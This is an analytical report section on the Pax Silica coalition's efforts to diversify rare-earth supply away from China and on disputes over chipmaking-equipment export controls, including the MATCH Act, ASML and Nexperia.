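Paul Wong and Jacob White of the asset manager Sprott, quoted by ChinaTechNews.com, expect the yttrium gap to narrow. They think even a smaller premium could make Western projects viable if buyers signed long contracts with a minimum price. Sprott sells a fund that invests in rare-earth companies outside China, so it has an interest in the hopeful part of this forecast. Most manufacturers could afford to pay more. The IEA calculates that if rare-earth prices tripled, the cost of a car would rise by only 0.1 per cent. It is harder to persuade a carmaker to commit for ten years to a supplier that may soon charge much more than rival carmakers pay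 elsewhere.

### What Pax Silica has added

Pax Silica has announced little money of its own for replacing Chinese rare earths. In March 2026 the State Department said it intended, "working with Congress", to allocate $250 million to a Pax Silica Fund for minerals, infrastructure and manufacturing, according to LatestLY, an Indian news site. Even if the whole sum went to rare earths, it would cover less than 0.5% of the investment the IEA considers necessary.

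Helberg said the United States would administer a consortium of investors, including SoftBank, Singapore's Temasek and Abu Dhabi's Mubadala, with up to $1 trillion in assets, according to Bloomberg Government's *US to Put $250 Million Toward Supply Chain Investment Fund* (2026). That figure is the total these investors manage, and they have already invested most of it elsewhere. Bean's *An Unstructured U.S. Critical Mineral Strategy Takes Shape* calls the initial $250 million modest and says Helberg wants the fund to grow to $1 trillion.

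The coalition's first infrastructure project is a 4,000-acre (about 16 square kilometres) industrial zone at New Clark City in the Philippines. The State Department announced the plan in April 2026 (Manila Bulletin, 2026), and Helberg unveiled a ceremonial marker there on 30 May (Gulf News, *Why the Philippines could become a critical link*). *Dissecting the “Pax” in Pax Silica and Manila’s Opportunity* (Australian Institute of International Affairs, 2026) reports a forecast, given at a Philippine Senate hearing in August, of 200,000 direct jobs and about $70 billion of investment over ten years.

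The planners hope to use the country's mineral reserves, but they mainly want chip and AI manufacturing, so the zone may do little to relieve the shortage of rare-earth refineries. The zone also builds on earlier American policy. Washington promised $15 million for the surrounding Luzon Economic Corridor in July 2025, five months before Pax Silica existed (SLDinfo, 2026).

National governments have paid for most of the progress on rare earths. CSIS counts more than $7.3 billion in commitments from five American departments and agencies. The deal with MP Materials predates Pax Silica, as do the minerals agreements Washington signed with Australia, Japan and Saudi Arabia in October and November 2025. Later projects have also relied on national budgets. In June 2026 the Pentagon lent $500 million to a rare-earth refiner (Stutt, 2026, *Rare-earth refiner gets $500M loan from Pentagon to build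 ‘Freedom Facility’*). In October Australia conditionally approved A$180 million for a project by Astron and Energy Fuels (McClelland, 2026, *Australia to fund rare earths project with A$180M*).

Many of these sums are still promises. Several of the largest items on CSIS's list are letters of intent, and the IEA has found that governments pay out considerably less for critical minerals than they commit.

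### Whether members can pool their strengths

The case for a coalition, whatever the size of its fund, is that countries need one another's capabilities. The IEA supports Helberg on this point, noting that few regions have the ore, technology, skilled workers and customers to build a whole supply chain. Byrappa, Buzna and Kováts (2026), of the Hungarian Institute of International Affairs, divide the AI supply chain into 12 steps, from mining to final assembly, and identify at least one Pax Silica signatory that can contribute to each. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* (2026) credits the initiative with choosing members for their capabilities and addressing minerals, energy and chips together. Under earlier American schemes, a country could be a favoured partner in one field and a second-class one in another.

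The Hungarian paper is much less confident that members can replace Chinese supply. It argues that the system remains vulnerable unless members dominate every step, and that China would still control refining even if Taiwan, the Netherlands and Canada all signed. Requiring dominance at every step seems too strict, since members could withstand a cut-off if they had enough capacity to keep essential factories running. CSIS proposes a more useful test, which includes whether members import much less from China and whether production elsewhere could continue if any single plant closed.

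The United States cannot yet replace Chinese rare earths. In 2025 American production of rare-earth compounds and metals was the highest in decades but met only a third of consumption, and 71 per cent of imports came from China. From January 2027, Pentagon rules bar American arms makers from using Chinese rare-earth magnets. CSIS doubted in the spring that they could comply without significantly more capacity.

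The Atlantic Council sets three conditions for Pax Silica's success. The first, and the most relevant to rare earths, is that Pax Silica finances refining in the countries that mine the ore, because Australia and India cannot supply enough on their own. Kazakhstan, Argentina and Chile have since signed the Declaration, which widens the choice of suppliers but does not build refineries. The second is a plan to train skilled workers and let them move between members. The IEA also reports a shortage of such workers in every country outside China. The third, common standards, mainly concerns exports of AI products.

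Teer (2026), in *Beijing’s Critical Raw Material Weapon*, a study for the EU Institute for Security Studies, is more pessimistic. He finds that American, Japanese and European efforts are not on track to replace either the volume or the range of Chinese production within ten years. He proposes that Europe, the rest of the G7 and partners such as South Korea and Australia adopt a joint price floor, followed by tariffs and by public purchasing rules that favour one another's materials. This would give a refinery in one country guaranteed customers in the others. But it would require binding commitments, which Pax Silica does not have, and the United States is pursuing its planned minerals trade bloc separately. Teer also warns that American and Japanese programmes mostly prioritise their own companies, so new supplies in one member country may not reach another.

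Kemp doubts that the danger justifies such an expensive response. He accepts that China's dominance is a real security concern, but notes that China has mostly used its controls in response to restrictions by the United States and its allies. He argues that China hurts itself when it uses them, because it forfeits the benefits its industry was built to provide. As long as trade stays open, Chinese subsidies make minerals cheaper for everyone else. Countries that adopt a price floor give up part of that benefit in return for security.

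China's share of refining has fallen since 2023, which lends some support to Kemp's argument that the controls hurt China because customers who fear being cut off look for other suppliers. The risk of losing customers restrains China less for minor metals such as yttrium, which earn Chinese exporters very little.

### The truce and Japan

Japan's experience in 2026 shows that the truce between Washington and Beijing gives other members little protection. In January, two months after suspending its October notices, China tightened controls on dual-use exports to Japan. According to Teer, China halted exports of certain critical raw materials to Japan in early 2026. He interprets this as punishment for Prime Minister Takaichi's statement that Japanese forces could intervene if China used force against Taiwan. This is also hard to fit into Kemp's account, because Takaichi's remark was not a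 trade restriction.

Japan had prepared for longer than any other member. It had invested in foreign mines since 2011, reduced its use of rare earths and kept its own magnet industry. These measures gave it some alternatives, but it still relied on Chinese supplies.

Other members have fared differently. In November 2025, Chinese magnet shipments to Europe were 60 per cent higher than a year earlier, while those to the United States were 11 per cent lower. Between that month and September 2026, American imports of the controlled compounds and metals averaged 19.3 tonnes a month, a quarter of the level before the April controls. A European carmaker that can buy Chinese magnets again has less reason to pay extra for magnets made elsewhere, while an American engine maker without enough yttrium urgently needs a new supplier. The truce thus weakens the members' unity by giving them different problems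 at different times.

The truce has not removed the incentive to diversify. In the spring of 2026, dysprosium and terbium cost about five times as much in Europe as in China. By mid-November, dysprosium cost nearly 22 times as much and terbium about 11 times. Buyers outside China were paying these premiums for secure supplies even though the truce was still in force.

Stockpiles would give members more time. The IEA estimates that storing a year's worth of exposed imports for all countries outside China would have a net operating cost of only about $200 million. But the stockpiles would be hard to fill because, according to MERICS, China appears to approve enough exports for current production but not for stockpiling. Members with spare material could help a member that China has cut off, but the Declaration does not oblige them to.

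## Chipmaking equipment and whether China can do without foreign suppliers

China depends on Pax Silica's members for the machines that make advanced chips, while they depend on China for magnets. Chinese companies now make good substitutes for several kinds of machine, but they cannot yet replace the most important kind, the lithography machines made by the Dutch company ASML. The American and Dutch governments disagree over how far to exploit this dependence.

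### What a chip factory needs

A chip consists of dozens of patterned layers on a silicon wafer. To make each layer, a factory deposits a thin film, coats it with a light-sensitive chemical called resist, uses light to print a pattern in the resist, and etches away the film that the remaining resist doesn't cover. Inspection machines check for defects between steps.

Pax Silica members supply the leading chipmaking equipment. ASML dominates lithography and relies on two German companies, Zeiss for optics and Trumpf for lasers. Nikon and Canon of Japan make less advanced lithography machines. Japan also supplies resist and other very pure materials, and its largest toolmaker, Tokyo Electron, sells equipment for coating, deposition and etching. The American companies Applied Materials and Lam Research specialise in deposition and etching, and KLA in inspection. The Elcano Royal Institute counts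 more than 50 points in the chip supply chain where a single region has over 65 per cent of the world market.

The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Only ASML sells EUV machines. Older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use longer wavelengths, typically 248 or 193 nanometres. The best of them, immersion machines, use 193-nanometre light and sharpen the image with water between the lens and the wafer. A factory without EUV can still print very small features by splitting a pattern over several DUV exposures. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC has used this method to make advanced processors for Huawei.

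Every extra exposure takes time and can spoil chips. In an invented example where each exposure ruins 1 per cent of the chips and there are ten layers, about 90 per cent of the chips would work if each layer needed one exposure, but only 67 per cent if each needed four.

### The controls since 2022

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment used to make advanced chips. It also barred Americans from helping Chinese factories make such chips. The Netherlands was already withholding EUV machines from China, but Chinese factories could still buy many other advanced tools from Dutch and Japanese companies. In 2023, under American pressure, Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment, and the Netherlands began requiring them for its more advanced immersion machines.

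The United States updated its controls every year until December 2024. It has made no substantive change to the equipment rules since then, according to ChinaTalk's mid-2026 analysis, *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* The Commerce Department's 16 November rule concerns access to advanced chips.

Export controls still leave a large gap in servicing. American toolmakers are not allowed to maintain equipment in Chinese factories that make advanced chips, but ASML and Tokyo Electron are, even if they could no longer sell the same machine there. The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, would close this gap. The table compares the situation in late 2026 with what would happen under a June version of the bill if allies did not change their own rules.

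| Sale or service to China | Late 2026 | Under the June version of the MATCH Act |
|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | Barred | Barred |
| Immersion DUV machines | Possible with a licence | Presumption of refusal, except for existing foreign-owned factories |
| Dutch and Japanese servicing at advanced factories | Allowed | US licence required |
| American servicing at advanced factories | Barred | Barred |
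| Most other machines for mature-node factories | Generally allowed | Generally allowed, unless US officials list the machine or factory |

### How the MATCH Act would work

Members of both houses introduced the bill, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, in April 2026, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee has approved it. According to the Office of Senator Ricketts (2026), a sponsor, it would cover "chokepoint" equipment that China cannot produce itself and every factory run by the Chinese companies CXMT, Hua Hong, Huawei, SMIC and YMTC. Allies would have 150 days to adopt matching controls.

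In June, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Baumgartner, 2026) proposed a version for the annual defence bill that would extend the deadline to 240 days. American officials would spend the first 90 days identifying the machines and factories to control. They would also ask allies to refuse most exports of those machines to China and to require licences for servicing at those factories. Officials could extend the deadline once, by up to 60 days. If an ally missed it, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to that ally's companies. If this version became law in mid-December 2026, the deadline, before any extension, would fall in August 2027.

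The legal basis would be the American technology inside foreign machines. The June text covers foreign-made products with "more than zero percent" of controlled American content, and products containing chips that were presumably designed or made with American technology. China's suspended October 2025 rule on foreign-made magnets set a higher threshold of 0.1 per cent. ASML and Tokyo Electron could face fines and lose access to American components if they disobeyed.

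ChinaTalk argues that the bill would write the controls into law so that no future president could lift them unilaterally. The June version, however, would expire after five years. Congress may pass the bill in December as part of the defence legislation, according to Reuters' *Dutch PM calls proposed US curbs on chipmaking exports to China* (2026), but the final wording was still under negotiation in late November.

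### The Dutch objection

China accounts for about 20 per cent of ASML's sales this year, according to 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026), which cites the trade publication Digitimes. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates the proposed MATCH Act puts up to $9 billion of sales at risk. The Dutch government also objects to the bill because it believes each country should decide its own export controls.

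On June 24, the day before the second Pax Silica summit opened in Washington, NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026) reported that the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, was in the city to discuss the bill. It was the second such visit by Dutch ministers in a short time. The timing was awkward because the Netherlands was joining talks on coordinating the chip supply chain while lobbying against an American attempt to control the Dutch part of it.

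In September, Dutch Prime Minister Rob Jetten was still confident of a compromise on the MATCH Act, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten* (2026). By 2 December he was calling the bill "extremely unwise" and planning to raise it with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami. He has since announced that he will appeal directly to Congress (The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026)).

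Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden supported the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). Maros Sefcovic, the EU trade commissioner, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed" and that European controls were effective, with no leakage. But the American complaint is mainly about servicing that Dutch law permits, so better enforcement of European rules would not resolve it.

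American toolmakers also have a commercial grievance, as they gave up servicing work because they assumed allied companies would soon have to do the same. ChinaTalk notes that Washington has negotiated with the Dutch and Japanese since the Biden administration, and that both countries have tacitly accepted American jurisdiction in some smuggling cases. It contrasts this with 1982, when the Reagan administration, with little consultation, ordered European subsidiaries of American companies to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told the companies to continue, and Reagan withdrew the order within months.

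Pax Silica gives neither side a way to settle the matter. Its Declaration mentions only cooperation in enforcing each member's own policies, and the members' later agreement in San Francisco did not create a common list of controlled technologies, so the United States is relying on its domestic law.

China's State Council issued regulations on 7 April that allow countermeasures against foreign laws China considers unlawfully extraterritorial, according to People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026). ASML could then face American penalties for servicing a Chinese factory and Chinese penalties for refusing. China's suspension of its October 2025 rare-earth rules also expires on 10 January, shortly after Congress may vote.

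### Nexperia and mature-node chips

China has its own leverage in mature-node chips, which are made with older processes for cars, appliances and industrial equipment. Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple components such as transistors, belongs to the Chinese company Wingtech. In the autumn of 2025 the Dutch government took temporary powers over Nexperia's decisions, and an Amsterdam court suspended its chief executive, Wingtech's founder Zhang Xuezheng. China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations, which left carmakers short of cheap parts. Both governments eased their measures that November, but the dispute over the company continued.

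China's ban was powerful because, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*, about 70 per cent of Nexperia's shipments came from a plant in Dongguan that packages and tests chips. The plant needed wafers from Nexperia's European factories. When those deliveries stopped, the Chinese unit looked for other suppliers, and by September 2026 its head said it had gradually rebuilt its supply chain in China.

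In November 2026 Nexperia sued Wingtech, Zhang and two of its own Chinese units for $2 billion over that rebuilding, alleging that they had created a rival supply chain (Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* (2026)). Wingtech denies the allegations. In May it had announced its own claim in Guangdong, which it valued at about €1 billion (EconoTimes' *Nexperia Says It Seeks Damages From Wingtech, Founder in Dutch Court* (2026)).

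On 11 November the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech and related parties to withdraw certain claims in China or face penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech said it would appeal and that the order had no legal effect in China (Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026)). The court-appointed officials overseeing Nexperia are now looking for investors to take a majority or minority stake. They deny planning to split the company, but Wingtech says they have proposed separating the Chinese operations (Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026)).

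A Dutch court can control the parent company without controlling the Chinese plant that did most of its packaging. American equipment controls cannot quickly reduce the leverage this gives China, because mature-node chips do not require the most advanced machines.

### What a 45 per cent domestic share would mean

In the *Huanqiu* roundtable on the "silicon curtain", Zhang Weiwei wrote that China's overall "localisation rate" for chipmaking equipment reached 45 per cent in 2025. She gave no source for the figure and did not define it, so it could mean several things.

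Suppose a factory buys six Chinese machines for $5 million each and four foreign ones for $30 million each. Chinese suppliers provide 60 per cent of the machines but receive 20 per cent of the $150 million spent. If the factory already owned 90 foreign machines, 6 per cent of all its machines would be Chinese. A national average also depends on how many mature-node factories it includes, since they have more domestic machines to choose from.

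Even a precise average would not show whether the most important machines are Chinese or foreign. A factory with Chinese equipment for every step except lithography still needs a foreign machine to make a chip. Domestic tools may also contain foreign parts. The June version of the MATCH Act lists several parts that officials would have to assess, including light sources, optics and radio-frequency generators.

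ChinaTalk assesses each type of machine separately, which is more informative than the 45 per cent figure. It finds that Chinese etching and deposition tools are at or near the level advanced chips require, although they may process fewer wafers per hour and Chinese companies would struggle to make enough of them quickly. Chinese lithography machines have not reached that level.

China is trying to build its own EUV machine. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen had completed a prototype that generated EUV light but had not yet produced working chips. The government aimed to make chips with it by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Besides generating the light, the machine needs extremely precise mirrors, and it must run reliably for months before a factory can use it in mass production.

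Chinese factories are making advanced chips with imported DUV machines. Huawei unveiled another processor, the Kirin 9050 Pro, in September 2026, according to People's Daily Online. Such products show what Chinese companies can design and sell, but they show little about how many chips the factories can make or at what cost.

### Whether controls slow China or help its toolmakers

China makes many mature-node chips and some of its own chipmaking equipment. Brian Mast, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, therefore went too far when he said in April that without the controlled tools China "can't make their own chips" and probably would not be able to for years. His claim is more plausible for advanced chips. Lithography machines need constant maintenance, and ASML keeps staff at its customers' factories to calibrate them and replace parts. ChinaTalk cites experts who think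 the advanced tools in Chinese factories could be unusable within a year if foreign companies stopped servicing them.

ChinaTalk doubts that the factories would stop. Most of the engineers who service the machines in China are Chinese and could work directly for the factories, probably for higher pay. Parts would be harder to replace than engineers. A DUV machine's laser wears out, and the main suppliers are ASML's American subsidiary Cymer and the Japanese company Gigaphoton. Beijing RSLaser might provide a substitute, and unauthorised suppliers already sell copies of many parts. ChinaTalk was unsure whether the April bill would cover Cymer's and Gigaphoton's lasers. The June text makes their coverage more likely because it directs officials to consider light sources and lasers.

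ASML has called the bill a terrible idea and argues that a blockade would speed up China's development of its own equipment. *US bid to extend China tech curbs 'comes at allies' expense'* (Chen, 2026) reports that Chinese commentators agree. ASML has sales to protect and Beijing wants the controls lifted, but the mechanism they describe is real. A Chinese factory that can buy the best foreign tool has little reason to test an inferior domestic one. If the factory can no longer buy the foreign tool, the local toolmaker gains a customer, income and experience.

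Export controls can speed up China's replacement of foreign equipment and still slow its chipmaking for years. China's progress in etching and deposition supports ASML's warning, but it still relies on foreign lithography, which supports the case for controls. China had been subsidising its chip industry for years before October 2022, so the controls cannot account for all of its progress. The bill seems to allow for substitution by concentrating on machines that China does not yet make in volume at comparable quality. That list is likely to shrink as Chinese companies improve.

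### Elcano and CEPA on the coalition's design

American policy has been looser on chips than on equipment. In December 2025 the Trump administration authorised sales of Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip, to approved Chinese customers. Elcano interprets this as a "moving gap", in which Washington sells China older generations of chips and uses the income to finance the next. At the start of the Biden administration the United States aimed for a lead of four to five years, but Elcano estimates that the lead was six to 18 months by early 2026.

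Elcano concludes that Washington no longer considers it essential to slow its competitors down. That describes the H200 decision better than it describes Congress, which is trying to tighten the rules on equipment. The United States can allow chip sales while restricting equipment, because a chip gives the buyer computing power, whereas a lithography machine lets the buyer make chips for many years. Elcano also doubts that chip sales will keep China dependent on Nvidia, because Chinese companies design their systems to run on several suppliers' chips.

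The H200 decision also makes it harder for the United States to ask allies for restraint. Technology policy scholar Pablo Chavez, quoted by the Center for European Policy Analysis, summed up the American position in January 2026 as "Discipline for the coalition, carve-outs for Washington." The Dutch can similarly complain that the MATCH Act would restrict ASML's machines while Nvidia had permission to sell chips to China.

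In the same article, Christopher Cytera questioned the choice of members, noting that Taiwan and the Netherlands were only guests and that Germany, France and Italy had no seats of their own. He thought Washington had put political alignment ahead of industrial importance. Elcano, by contrast, argued that India and several South-East Asian countries were excluded because they lacked the most advanced capabilities.

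India, Germany, Italy and the EU have signed, which closes several of these gaps. Kazakhstan, Argentina and Chile have also signed, so the membership no longer fits Elcano's idea of a club for the technological frontier. Taiwan is still an observer, the Dutch signature remains unconfirmed and France has not joined. Germany's accession brought ASML's main optics supplier into the coalition, but in November Germany sided with the Dutch against the American bill.
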